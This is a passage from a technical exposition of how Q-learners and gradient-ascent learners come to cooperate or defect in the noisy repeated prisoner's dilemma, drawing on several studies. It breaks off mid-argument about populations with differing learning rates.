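Unlike an evolutionary search, a Q-learner has only one strategy, which it adjusts during play using the payoff from each round. Much of the research on Q-learners in this game comes from a worry that sellers' algorithms might learn to keep prices high together without anyone telling them to.

### How a Q-learner works

The simplest learner with memory distinguishes four states, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. For each state it keeps two numbers called Q-values, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Each Q-value estimates the total payoff if the learner makes that move now and the best available moves afterwards. In this total, a payoff k rounds ahead is multiplied by δᵏ, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1 and works like the probability that the game continues.

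After each round, the learner updates one of its eight numbers, the one for the state it was in and the move it made:

new Q = old Q + α × (payoff + δ × best Q in the new state − old Q).

The learning rate α determines how far a single round can shift an estimate. Suppose both players have just cooperated, and the learner's estimate for defecting in that state is 10. It defects while the other player cooperates, so it earns 5 under the standard payoffs. In the new state, where only the learner has defected, the higher of its two estimates is 8. If δ is 0.9 and α is 0.2, the payoff plus the discounted future value is 5 + 0.9 × 8 = 12.2, and the estimate rises from 10 to 10 + 0.2 × (12.2 − 10) = 10.44. The other seven estimates stay the same.

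The learner normally makes the move with the higher Q-value in its current state, so its strategy is a memory-one rule with four fixed responses. Only 16 such rules exist. Generous tit for tat with q = 1/3 isn't one of them, because it randomises, forgiving a defection a third of the time. The learner can only always forgive a particular one-sided defection or never forgive it.

### Exploration has the same effect on play as errors

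A learner that always made the move with the higher Q-value might never discover that the other move was better. Q-learners therefore explore by occasionally moving at random. Because these moves are random, Schaefer (2023) describes exploration as noise in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Both players see the move actually made, as with an implementation error. An exploring learner usually chooses between the two moves with equal probability, so an exploration rate of 10% amounts to an error rate of 5%. A Q-learner that keeps exploring therefore always trains with errors, even if the game itself has none.

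Exploration also provides information, because the learner credits the payoff to the move it actually made. An accidental defection therefore improves its estimate of what defecting earns. However, the update uses the best Q-value in the new state, which takes the partner's future errors into account but assumes the learner will make no more errors itself.

### Learning against an opponent that never forgives

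In *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Usui and Ueda (2021) trained a Q-learner against fixed opponents, with payoffs T = 6, R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0. The learner explored in 1% of rounds, so its error rate was 0.5%. One opponent played Grim, which cooperates only after mutual cooperation. They ran this match with a Grim player that made no errors and with one that had a 1% chance of making the wrong move.

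| Discount factor | Best reply to Grim | Rule learned, opponent makes no errors | Rule learned, opponent errs 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Grim | Grim | Grim |
| 0.2 | Always defect | Grim | Always defect |

Errors made the learner with the low discount factor less cooperative by correcting its mistaken ranking of cooperation above defection. Defecting against Grim earns more than cooperating if δ is below (T − R)/(T − P), which is 0.4 here. But when the opponent makes no errors, the first defection ends mutual cooperation permanently, so the learner can try defecting after mutual cooperation only once. All its Q-values start at 0 and its learning rate is 0.2, so this single trial raises the estimate for defecting to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, while the true value is 6.25. Two earlier rounds of mutual cooperation are enough to raise the estimate for cooperating to 1.47. Cooperation then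 keeps the higher Q-value in that state because mutual cooperation never occurs again.

An opponent that makes errors will sometimes cooperate by accident. If the learner happens to cooperate in the same round, mutual cooperation resumes and the learner can try defecting again. Once both players normally defect, this happens in only about one round in 20,000, but Usui and Ueda report that the learner updated both estimates often enough to compare them correctly.

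A Q-learner finds the best reply to a fixed opponent if it keeps trying every move in every state. Ueda (2021), in *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma*, notes that a tiny error probability in the opponent's rule can make up for missing trials. Errors let the learner test responses it would otherwise not use, much as they expose unused responses to selection in an evolving population. They may also increase cooperation. If a learner had underestimated the value of cooperating in a rare state, the extra trials would make it more cooperative.

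### Which rules two learners can keep

When both players learn, each one's best reply may change as the other's rule changes. Usui and Ueda let the players take turns learning and checked which of the 16 rules are best replies to themselves in every state. Only three passed:

- Always defect, at any discount factor.
- Grim, if δ is above (T − R)/(T − P).
- Win-stay, lose-shift, if δ is above (T − R)/(R − P).

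Tit for tat fails because it is too unforgiving towards its own copies. If a learner's partner always plays tit for tat, then under the standard payoffs with δ above 2/3, the learner does best by always cooperating, because leaving one defection unpunished ends a feud. Reward training can therefore produce complete forgiveness when the partner is fixed, but this forgiveness doesn't last if the partner is learning too. Kim and colleagues calculated that in a donation game with rare errors, the best reply to tit for tat is unconditional cooperation, and the best reply to unconditional cooperation is unconditional defection.

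The condition for win-stay, lose-shift depends on the payoffs. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, δ must be above 1/2. Under the standard payoffs, δ would have to be above 1, which is impossible, so the rule is no more stable for these learners than it was under selection. Ueda proved that all three rules remain equilibria for learners that remember more rounds.

### From mutual defection to win-stay, lose-shift

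Even if a cooperative rule is an equilibrium, learners may not reach it. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that they can, starting from constant defection. Their proof assumes that both players use the same set of Q-values. Without exploration, learning proceeds as follows:

1. Both players defect every round. The estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls towards its true value, P/(1 − δ).
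2. The estimate for cooperating in that state starts above this value, and neither player has tested it. When the estimate for defecting drops below it, both players cooperate in the same round.
3. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between cooperating together and defecting together. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls in turn.
4. When it drops below the untested estimate for cooperating, they start to cooperate after mutual cooperation too. They now play win-stay, lose-shift.

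To reach win-stay, lose-shift, the learners must start with Q-values in certain ranges. For example, in the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.6, the initial estimate for cooperating must be between 0 and 1.875 after mutual defection, and between 1.875 and 5 after mutual cooperation. When Bertrand and colleagues broke any one of their conditions on the initial values, the learners failed to reach the strategy.

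The shared Q-values matter most in step 2. Both players switch to cooperation at once, so their first attempt earns R. A learner with its own Q-values might switch alone, earn S, and learn not to cooperate. Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge that the proof depends on the players sharing Q-values.

With exploration, the guarantee is slightly weaker. If the exploration and learning rates are low enough, the players reach either win-stay, lose-shift or the alternating rule of step 3 with high probability. In experiments with 100 runs of 2,000 rounds per setting, cooperation was most likely when both rates were low, and it never emerged at an error rate of 20%. Bertrand and colleagues also trained a small neural network to estimate the Q-values. It first played a random opponent, which taught it to defect, and then played itself with gradually declining exploration. It also learned win-stay,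 lose-shift.

This partly agrees with the lesson from tournaments. Training on reward can produce a pair of agents that recovers from errors, but win-stay, lose-shift does this without being generous.

The proof also works without errors, so errors don't produce the rule. Without errors, the players never make different moves, so they never learn how to respond to a one-sided defection. They keep the response from their initial rule, which is to defect. This happens to be the first half of the repair, and training supplies the second half, which is to cooperate after mutual defection.

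The learned rule may not do well in a tournament either. Win-stay, lose-shift did badly in Wu and Axelrod's tournament, largely because constant defectors can exploit it. A learner in self-play may never meet a constant defector after the early rounds, so its later training may not correct this weakness.

### How much noise cooperation can withstand

Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, gave each player its own Q-values and kept exploration constant. These learners never settle permanently, because an unusual run of moves can always reverse the order of two Q-values and change a player's rule. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore asked what share of the time the players spend cooperating.

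They predict the answer from the gaps between Q-values. In each equilibrium, they find the state where the estimates for cooperating and defecting are closest, since a reversal is most likely there. The equilibrium with the larger minimum gap should last longer. In the donation game, if each player has an error rate of ε, their formula implies that win-stay, lose-shift outlasts constant defection when

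δ > 2c / [(1 − 2ε)(b − c − 2εb)].

Half of this value is enough to make win-stay, lose-shift an equilibrium at all. The table shows both thresholds.

| Error rate | Equilibrium, b = 3c | Equilibrium, b = 5c | Outlasts defection, b = 5c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| 5% | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 10% | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| 20% | None | 0.83 | None |

"None" means that no discount factor below 1 is high enough. At b = 3c, win-stay, lose-shift can't outlast defection at any error rate. If errors are very rare and δ is close to 1, the condition for outlasting defection becomes b > 3c. Selection works very differently from Q-learning, but in Sigmund's analysis of selection, win-stay, lose-shift has a larger basin of attraction than defection under the same condition.

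Meylahn and Schäfer tested their formula on 13,680 combinations of payoffs, discount factors, learning rates and error rates, with ten runs of 200 million rounds for each. Error rates ranged from 5% to 10%. The formula scored between 0.85 and 0.95 on a measure where perfect prediction scores 1 and always giving the same answer scores at most 0.5. The standard payoffs, once rescaled, fall within the range they tested, and the formula predicts that defection dominates for those payoffs at every discount factor.

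Grim almost never appeared in these simulations. Errors are a likely reason, because two Grim players who fall into mutual defection can return to cooperation only if both err in the same round. Noise therefore seems to favour the cooperative equilibrium that repairs mistakes over the other cooperative equilibria, but more noise also makes it harder to sustain against constant defection.

Schaefer's earlier simulations, with exploration rates from 1% to 10%, support the same conclusion. The more the learners explored, the more strongly the payoffs had to favour cooperation before cooperative rules emerged. When the payoffs favoured it very strongly, unconditional cooperation often replaced win-stay, lose-shift. Meylahn and Schäfer found unconditional cooperation mainly where R was close to T. A player there gains almost nothing by defecting against a cooperator, and imprecise Q-values can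 easily fail to reflect such a small difference, so the result may not show that noise produces generosity.

### Random variation in learning

Randomness in training comes from the updates as well as the moves. Each update relies on a limited sample of play, so the Q-values fluctuate even when neither player's rule changes. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, tried to separate the effect of these fluctuations from that of exploration.

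Two independent learners used a close relative of Q-learning that accounts for the learner's own future exploration. The table shows how often each of three ways of updating led to win-stay, lose-shift under favourable settings.

| How the players update | Share reaching win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|
| Both switch at once to the best reply to the other's current rule | At most 1.6% |
| Both move gradually, using exact average payoffs | At most 40–50% |
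| Both move gradually, using payoffs from samples of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds | Over 80% |

The first figure corresponds to 4 of the 256 possible pairs of starting rules. Gradual learning raises the share considerably, and sampling variation then roughly doubles it. In the sampled runs, the number of pairs playing Grim or always defect rose and then fell, while the number playing win-stay, lose-shift kept rising. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that random fluctuations dislodge learners more easily from Grim and always defect than from win-stay, lose-shift.

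Varying the sample size from 1,000 to 10,000 rounds produced no consistent pattern, which fits this explanation less well. Larger samples make updates less random, so they should eventually weaken the effect. Perhaps even the largest samples left enough variation for learners to escape from defection.

Exploration had a clearer effect. At an exploration rate of 30% (an error rate of 15%), cooperation was low. At 3%, learners took longer to reach win-stay, lose-shift than at intermediate rates. Ordinary learners, which update after every round, needed around a million rounds to reach high cooperation, while those that learned from samples needed about 100,000. Barfuss and Meylahn suspect that a well-known early experiment by Sandholm and Crites found little cooperation partly because its runs were too short.

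Barfuss and Meylahn distinguish both of these from noise in payoffs and noise in observations. They cite work in which payoff noise with occasional very large jumps promoted cooperation among reinforcement learners, and work in which inaccurate observations sped up learning or made social dilemmas less severe. These experiments on win-stay, lose-shift don't test observation errors, because both learners always see the previous round correctly. Two players who already use the rule can recover from a perception error, but that doesn't show that learners would acquire the rule if they often disagreed about what had happened.

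### Cooperation that disappears after two million rounds

A long stretch of cooperation also doesn't guarantee that cooperation will last. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, studied Q-learners with no memory of earlier rounds, playing for the standard payoffs. These learners choose every move at random, with the higher-Q-value move more likely. In one run with δ = 0.8, two learners that started out fairly cooperative soon cooperated almost all the time. After about two million rounds, cooperation collapsed, and the players eventually began to oscillate between more and less cooperative behaviour.

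Players without memory can't punish defection, so mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium for them. It lasts as long as it does because the learners rarely defect and so rarely update their estimates for defecting. With that run's settings, a learner whose Q-value for cooperating is 10 points higher than its Q-value for defecting defects only about once in 22,000 rounds. The learning rate is 0.01, so each defection moves the estimate only 1% of the way to its correct value. The impatient learner that faced Grim cooperated for a similar reason, having defected too rarely to learn what defecting was worth.

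Goll and colleagues also note that earlier deterministic models update every Q-value at every step, which ordinary Q-learning doesn't do, so those models describe learners that collect a large sample before each update. The 40–50% in Barfuss and Meylahn's comparison also applies to such learners. It is a fair baseline for their sampled learners, but for learners that update after every round, some of the difference from that baseline could come from rarely updated estimates instead of random fluctuations.

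Cooperation between win-stay, lose-shift players has a firmer basis, because each player's response to a defection makes defecting unprofitable when the discount factor is high enough. A high cooperation rate alone can't distinguish a pair of these players from Goll and colleagues' learners.

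## Two agents learning by gradient ascent under noise

A Q-learner with one round of memory must either always forgive a given kind of defection or never forgive it. A gradient learner adjusts probabilities, so it could learn to forgive, for example, one defection in three. In the simplest case, which has an exact solution, two identical learners with reactive strategies (p, q) play a very long donation game, and each adjusts its own strategy as if the other's were fixed.

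### Deriving the gradient

Errors turn the intended probabilities p and q into p′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)p and q′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)q. A player's responsiveness is then r′ = p′ − q′ = (1 − 2ε)(p − q).

1. Suppose you cooperate in a share x of rounds and your partner in a share y. Your average payoff is by − cx.
2. Your partner cooperates with probability q′ after you defect, and that probability is higher by r′ after you cooperate. So y = q′ + r′x, and your payoff is bq′ + (br′ − c)x.
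3. You can change only x. Cooperating more raises your payoff if your partner's r′ is above c/b and lowers it if r′ is below c/b.
4. Your own cooperation rate is x = p′y + q′(1 − y), where p′ and q′ are now yours. Raising p′ adds cooperation in the share y of rounds that follow your partner's cooperation, and raising q′ adds it in the remaining 1 − y. Your partner's later responses multiply both effects by the same amount, 1/(1 − r′²) when the two rules are identical.
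5. By the cooperation-rate formula for two identical players, y = q′/(1 − r′), so 1 − y = (1 − p′)/(1 − r′).

Putting these together gives

slope for p = K × q′(br′ − c)

slope for q = K × (1 − p′)(br′ − c)

where K = (1 − 2ε)/[(1 − r′)²(1 + r′)], which is always positive. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* derives the same expressions, apart from the factor 1 − 2ε, because it treats p′ and q′ themselves as the strategy.

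Both slopes contain br′ − c, so a learner either raises both its probability of returning cooperation and its probability of forgiving defection, or lowers both.

### Errors give learners a reason to forgive

Without errors, two learners with p = 1 and any positive q cooperate in every round. Neither ever sees a defection, so how it would respond to one doesn't affect its payoff. In the formula, 1 − p′ is zero, so the gradient for q is also zero. Once a pair reaches p = 1, q stays at its current value, whether that is 0.1 or 0.5.

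With errors, 1 − p′ equals ε at p = 1, so generosity starts to affect the payoff. The table shows how steeply a learner's payoff rises with q when b = 3, c = 1 and p = 1. A slope of 0.39 means raising q by 0.01 adds about 0.0039 points per round.

| Generosity of both learners, q | No errors | 1% errors | 5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit for tat) | Undefined | 24.0 | 4.03 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
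| 0.4 | 0 | 0.028 | 0.086 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| 0.8 | 0 | −0.005 | −0.026 |

Tit-for-tat learners therefore have a strong incentive to become more forgiving, and even a small increase in generosity raises their payoff. At q = 0, the incentive is greater when errors are rarer, because a little generosity then ends feuds that would otherwise last much longer. At q = 0.2, the incentive is greater when errors are more frequent, because generosity already ends most feuds quickly and more errors mean more feuds to shorten.

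The slope reaches zero when r′ = c/b. With p = 1, this happens at

q = 1 − c/[b(1 − 2ε)],

which is 0.63 at a 5% error rate. This is the same limit that selection places on generosity. Two learners that begin near tit for tat and take small enough steps will climb towards it, so in this case the usual lesson about noise holds for trained agents too.

A learner's own randomness can substitute for errors. If p is 0.95 and the game has no errors, each learner still defects one time in twenty after the other cooperates, so generosity has a gradient. That gradient disappears only when p is exactly 1.

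### What happens beyond the limit

If both learners have p = 1 and q slightly above 0.63, each can earn more by cooperating less. At a 5% error rate, p initially falls about twelve times as fast as q because most rounds follow a cooperative move and so depend on p. The learners return cooperation less often but forgive defection almost as often as before. This makes them even less responsive to each other's moves, which strengthens the incentive to defect, and cooperation breaks down.

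*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* proves that identical learners can't return to generous tit for tat once r′ has fallen below c/b, if their steps aren't too large. In a simulation with b = 2c, raising every learner's generosity one millionth above the limit sent them all to defection. The proof and the simulation cover any number of identical learners, including two.

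The limit is therefore precarious, because learners approach it from below but nothing brings them back if a disturbance pushes them above it. Errors make the pair more generous, which moves them closer to the point of collapse.

Learners can also overshoot the limit. Suppose both start at tit for tat with 1% errors and multiply each slope by a learning rate of 0.05. The first step would raise q by 1.2, so q stops at its maximum of 1. Both players then cooperate unconditionally, which makes defection profitable, and they end up defecting. With 5% errors, the same learning rate raises q only to 0.20, well short of the limit. Whether tit-for-tat learners become generous, as predicted, therefore depends on step size as well as the error rate.

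### Starting from random play

Learners that start with p = q = 0.5 ignore each other's moves, so r′ is 0. Cooperating then lowers a learner's payoff by c without making the other learner more likely to cooperate. With b = 3, c = 1 and 5% errors, the slopes of the payoff with respect to p and q are both −0.45.

The slopes make p′ and q′ change in the ratio q′ to 1 − p′, so (1 − p′)² + q′² stays constant until the learners reach the edge of the possible strategies. On a graph of p′ against q′, they move along a circle centred on error-free tit for tat. Starting from p = q = 0.5, they reach q = 0 when p is about 0.27. They then move along that edge until p is also 0, but more slowly, because their partners rarely cooperate and so p seldom matters. Without errors, they would stop at q = 0 and p = 0.29 but still defect permanently.

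The next table gives the outcomes for identical learners that start at a random point in the square of all (p, q), with b = 3c and very small steps. Percentages are rounded.

| Error rate | Both probabilities fall at first | End in defection | Stop at partial cooperation | Reach p = 1 and keep cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 65% | 15% | 20% |
| 5% | 80% | 70% | 12% | 18% |
| 10% | 83% | 76% | 9% | 16% |
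| 20% | 90% | 88% | 3% | 9% |

Errors make learners less responsive, so two gradient learners fail to reach cooperation from more starting points. Errors increase generosity only among learners that were already responsive enough to cooperate. Averaged over random starting points, noise makes the two learners less likely to cooperate.

Pairs in the fourth column stop where r′ is exactly c/b, cooperating in less than half of rounds. At that point neither agent gains or loses by changing how often it cooperates, but they stay there only if they remain exactly alike. Suppose A becomes slightly more responsive than B. B now gains by cooperating more, and because most rounds follow a defection, it mainly raises q. That makes B less responsive, so A gains by cooperating less. A mainly lowers its own q, which makes it even more responsive and widens the difference between them.

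Learners that start with different strategies generally do much worse. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* simulated 1,000 isolated pairs. It drew each learner's starting strategy separately and used b = 2c, an error rate of 0.1% and small random disturbances to every update. After 1,240 steps, 98.9% of pairs cooperated in fewer than 5% of rounds, and the other 1.1% cooperated almost all the time.

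The circular paths imply that about 11% of identical pairs would reach lasting cooperation in this game. The difference makes sense because each learner's direction depends on its partner's responsiveness. When b = 2c, a random strategy has a one-in-eight chance of being responsive enough, so the chance that both learners' strategies are is one in 64, or 1.6%. The random disturbances could also explain some of the difference.

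### Evolution by small mutations follows the same equations

Adaptive dynamics models evolution when mutations are rare and tiny. Everyone in the population uses the same rule until a mutant appears with a slightly different one. If the mutant earns more against the residents than they earn against one another, its rule takes over. LaPorte and colleagues describe how the population then moves in the direction that most increases a single mutant's payoff against the current residents.

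Each of two identical learners makes this same calculation. A learner treats its partner's rule as fixed, just as the mutant faces residents whose rule is fixed, and in both cases everyone soon has the new rule. The slopes derived above therefore describe both processes, except for their speed.

*A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics* (LaPorte and Nowak, 2023) describes how a population playing reactive strategies evolves without errors. The population can't enter or leave the region where p − q exceeds c/b. Inside that region p and q both rise, and outside it both fall. An evolving population can therefore get stuck in defection, just as a pair of gradient learners can.

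Populations escape defection through mutants that differ greatly from the residents. For example, with b = 3, c = 1 and 5% errors, residents that intend to cooperate 10% of the time, whatever their partners do, actually cooperate in 14% of rounds. Gradient learners that start with this rule only become less cooperative. Suppose a mutant then appears that never forgives a defection but returns cooperation half the time.

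| Residents (p, q) | Residents' score | Mutant (p, q) | Mutant's score against residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.28 | (0.5, 0) | 0.31 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.18 | (1, 0.6) | 0.40 |

The first mutant succeeds because it cooperates less than the residents, which saves it some of the cost, while they give it the same benefit as before. If its rule takes over, the population earns less than before, but its members now respond to cooperation strongly enough that a generous mutant earns more than twice as much as they do. No series of small improvements leads from the first rule to the last.

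The takeover in the first row isn't certain. Each rule does better than the other when it is rare, so the two could coexist. In LaPorte and Nowak's basic model, any mutant with a higher score against the residents replaces them. In an extended version, mutants like this one replace the residents only some of the time.

Their models draw every mutant at random from the whole range of strategies and occasionally let one take over regardless of its score. In both versions, cooperation is then more common than defection in the long run among strategies with p above q if b is more than 2 + √2 (about 3.4) times c. If mutants can also have q above p, b has to be about 4.4 times c for cooperation to be more common in the basic version when a mutant takes over regardless of its score one time in 10,000. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (2016) simulates a more realistic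 process, introduced by Lorens Imhof and Martin Nowak in 2010, in which a mutant takes over with the probability given by the Moran process. In those simulations, generous tit for tat was the most common strategy when b exceeded 4c.

So at b = 3c, where the usual argument allows a generosity of about two thirds, even large mutations don't make cooperation the more common outcome in these models. Large mutations let populations escape defection, but also fall back into it.

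*The Evolvability of Cooperation under Local and Non-Local Mutations* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2015) compared small and large mutations in memory-one strategies. A small mutation changed one of a strategy's four probabilities of cooperating by 0.001, and a large one replaced it with a random number. From a million random starting points, populations with small mutations reached stable cooperation less often and stable defection more often than populations with large mutations.

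Once populations cooperated, however, cooperation lasted longer with small mutations. Unused responses drift here too, until the rule no longer deters defection, but small steps make the drift very slow. In one run, ten million small mutations produced a single switch between defection and cooperation.

Large mutations may also explain why cooperation could evolve from random play in the simulations by Iliopoulos and colleagues, although their players differed from the gradient learners above in memory, payoffs and opponents too.

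Selection and reward training therefore seem to differ partly because selection can make large jumps while reward training takes small steps. Variety also contributes to the difference. Adaptive dynamics assumes that everyone uses the same rule at a time, but frequent mutations keep many rules in the population at once. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* finds that this variety makes cooperation easier to evolve.

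### Learners that slow down near certainty

The learners described so far change p and q directly and stop when a probability reaches 0 or 1. Many learning programs instead adjust an unrestricted number θ and convert it into a probability with the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which always gives a value strictly between 0 and 1.

Changing θ slightly changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. The slope for θ is therefore p(1 − p) times the slope for p. When the learner moves θ by an amount proportional to that slope, converting the move back into a change in p multiplies it by p(1 − p) again:

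change in p ≈ learning rate × [p(1 − p)]² × slope for p.

The replicator equation has a similar factor. In a population with only two rules, the share x using one of them changes at a rate of x(1 − x) times the difference between its score and the other rule's. A rare rule spreads slowly even if it does well, because there are few players using it to copy. A logistic learner changes even more slowly near 0 and 1, because its factor is squared.

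For two learners close to tit for tat, with p = 0.99 and q = 0.01, the slope for q is about 3.3 at a 5% error rate. With a learning rate of 0.01, a learner that adjusts q directly raises it by 0.033 in one step. A logistic learner has just as much to gain from forgiving, but it raises q by only about 0.000003, roughly 10,000 times less.

A trained agent that still plays almost strict tit for tat may therefore have stalled. Its rule would then reflect where training started, or how long it lasted, more than which rule the payoffs favour. Nearly constant defection can last for the same reason. The extra factors are always positive, so they don't change which way either probability moves or let identical learners cross from r′ below c/b to r′ above it.

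### Shorter games and other payoffs

The derivation assumes players care equally about all future rounds. If they discount each later round by a factor δ, the return on cooperation comes one round later, so the condition for raising both probabilities becomes δbr′ > c. With b = 3, c = 1 and 5% errors, the limit on generosity falls from 0.63 to 0.59 when δ is 0.9, and to 0.26 when δ is 0.5. If δ is below 0.37, learners gain by cooperating less even against strict tit for tat.

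Discounting also makes the incentive to forgive much weaker near tit for tat, because most of the weight in the discounted payoff falls on rounds before a feud is likely to begin. At a 1% error rate with δ = 0.9, the slope of the payoff in q is about 0.55 for two tit-for-tat learners that start by cooperating, compared with 24 in the undiscounted game. The learning rate that carried them past the limit in one step without discounting would raise q by only 0.03 here.

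The outcome also depends on the payoffs. Under the standard payoffs, unlike in the donation game, the return on an extra act of cooperation depends on how often the players already cooperate, because defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. LaPorte and Nowak's analysis of general payoffs implies that reactive strategies can then settle at intermediate levels of cooperation. For example, if identical learners start without errors at p = 1 and q = 0.4, which is above the limit of one third, cooperation falls to about half of rounds and stops there. In the donation game, learners that start above the limit end up defecting almost completely. As before, the strategies of a partly cooperative pair may diverge if the learners differ slightly.

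### Remembering one's own move

Reactive learners can't represent win-stay, lose-shift, but memory-one learners can. LaPorte and colleagues followed the gradient for memory-one strategies from 6,561 evenly spaced starting points, with b = 10c and no errors.

| Where the path ended | Starting points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperating after mutual cooperation | 1,835 | 28% |
| Never cooperating after mutual defection | 1,375 | 21% |
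| Elsewhere on the boundary, with some other response at 0 or 1 | 2,964 | 45% |
| At a rule that fixes the opponent's score whatever it does | 387 | 6% |

Each path was stopped when it reached the boundary, so the paths in the third group might have ended up elsewhere if they had continued. Even with such a large benefit, all four probabilities initially fell at half of the starting points, and all four rose at only 22%.

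Once both players always cooperate after mutual cooperation, their probabilities of cooperating after the other three outcomes receive no gradient unless errors occur. With errors, a memory-one learner could also learn to repair mistakes.

Small steps can also preserve cooperative rules that a larger change would defeat. Suppose b = 1.5, c = 1 and both players use (1, 0, 0, 0.6), a version of win-stay, lose-shift that cooperates after mutual defection 60% of the time. Each earns 0.5 a round. A player that defects once and then returns to the rule gains 1 point immediately but loses about 1.7 over the following rounds, so a slight tendency to defect lowers its payoff. But a player that always defects against this rule averages 0.56. A gradient learner would never reach constant defection through small improvements, while a population with large mutations could. LaPorte and colleagues conclude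 that more memory-one rules can sustain cooperation when mutants resemble their parents.

*Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory* (Balabanova, Duong and Hilbe, 2024) extends one of LaPorte and colleagues' results to longer memories. In the donation game, every path a population can follow has a counterpart that runs backwards in time with cooperation and defection exchanged. For reactive strategies, this means that if a rule with p = 1 resists small changes, its mirror image with q = 0 does not. At b = 3c without errors, two thirds of the rules with p = 1 resist such changes, compared with one third of those with q = 0. Yet most random starting points lead to defection, so the share of cooperative rules that are stable is a poor guide to how often learners will reach one.

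### Learning from samples and with neural networks

Real learners rarely know their exact gradient, so they estimate it from a limited number of rounds. The effect of generosity is especially hard to estimate because generosity matters only after the partner defects. If two learners have p = 1 and q = 0.4, each sees about 109 defections in 1,000 rounds at a 5% error rate, but only about 24 at a 1% error rate. Errors therefore give agents a reason to forgive and also produce the defections they need to learn to do so.

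The effect on payoff is also small compared with the normal variation between rounds. At the 5% error rate, raising q from 0.40 to 0.41 adds less than 0.001 points a round, while the payoff in a single round typically varies by about 1 point. A learner that compared its average payoffs before and after the change would need well over a million rounds to detect the difference reliably. Methods that connect payoffs to individual moves can need fewer rounds, but they also have few defections to learn from.

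Random variation in the estimates could help learners leave a bad rule, as it seemed to do for Barfuss and Meylahn's learners. But for reactive gradient learners near the limit on generosity, a small upward disturbance can start a collapse. Nearly all the simulated pairs above ended in defection despite random disturbances in their updates.

That simulation added the same amount of variation to every update, whereas sampling errors depend on what the players do. It also used a single rate of errors in play, so it can't show whether more noise would have made the learners more or less cooperative.

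A neural network complicates the calculation because the same weights affect its responses in many situations, whereas a learner in the reactive model can change q without changing p. Training a network on the many rounds that follow cooperation may also alter its response to defection, even if the sample contains no defections. The network could therefore become more or less forgiving for reasons that have little to do with the payoff from forgiving. It can also represent rules with longer memories, for which the limit of 0.63 no longer applies.

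In most experiments with richer learners, pairs also struggle to cooperate. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* cites work by Jakob Foerster and colleagues showing that cooperation is hard to reach in a larger strategy space when learners don't anticipate each other's updates. It also reports that two agents in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* typically failed to reach the best joint outcome when each followed its own gradient. The small network that Bertrand and colleagues trained did learn win-stay, lose-shift in self-play, but it used Q-learning, and both players used the same estimates.

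## Populations of gradient learners, and learners that anticipate each other

Pairs of gradient learners usually end up defecting, while evolving populations sometimes become generous. The two cases differ in both the update rule and the range of partners. The table separates these two factors, using results for reactive strategies.

| Update rule | One partner, or a population that shares one rule | Many partners with different rules |
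|---|---|---|
| Selection | With tiny mutations, most starting points lead to defection | Defection at first, then sometimes tit for tat and generosity |
| Gradient ascent | Most pairs end in defection | Generous cooperation, if enough reciprocators survive the early stages |

The outcomes differ more between the columns than between the rows, which suggests that partners matter more than the update rule. But the four cells come from separate studies with different payoffs. Experiments that change the partners and keep the update rule the same are better evidence.

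### Changing partners after every step

Alex McAvoy, Yoichiro Mori and Joshua Plotkin ran such an experiment in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*. They gave 1,000 learners random memory-one strategies and had them play for the standard payoffs in games averaging 10,000 rounds. At each step, every learner played one partner and adjusted its strategy slightly, following the gradient, to improve its payoff against that partner. Learners kept the same partner throughout in one condition and drew a new one from the whole population before every step in the other.

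Over 100 runs, the learners with fixed partners ended with an average payoff slightly above 1, the payoff for mutual defection. A few pairs reached full cooperation. When learners kept changing partners, the average payoff fell at first, then rose to 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation.

McAvoy and colleagues also replaced the gradient with trial and error. A learner tried a nearby strategy against its current partner and kept it if it earned more. The population still did very well, so the result doesn't depend on learners knowing their exact gradient.

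To see how the population recovers, they modelled an infinite population with reactive strategies. Most learners first move towards constant defection, but some stay close to tit for tat. Defectors who meet these reciprocators gain by cooperating more, and the reciprocators gain by becoming more forgiving. The population settles on strategies that return cooperation and forgive some defections, but not too many. Nowak and Sigmund's imitating populations followed a similar path.

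Changing partners doesn't help in every game. In the battle of the sexes, where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, fixed pairs did better than the mixed population. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, small groups didn't always reach the best payoff.

### A population that updates all at once

In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, published in October 2026, James Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 learners with random reactive strategies in the donation game with b = 2c. At each step, all the learners moved along the gradient of their average payoff against the whole population. In one version, every learner had a learning rate of 0.2. In the other, the rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.39, with the same average.

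Everyone ended up defecting when learning rates were equal, but with different rates almost everyone ended up close to the rule (0.999, 0.499). A player with this rule nearly always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and does so about half the time after a defection. Two players with this rule cooperate in 99.8% of rounds.

The slow learners make the difference:

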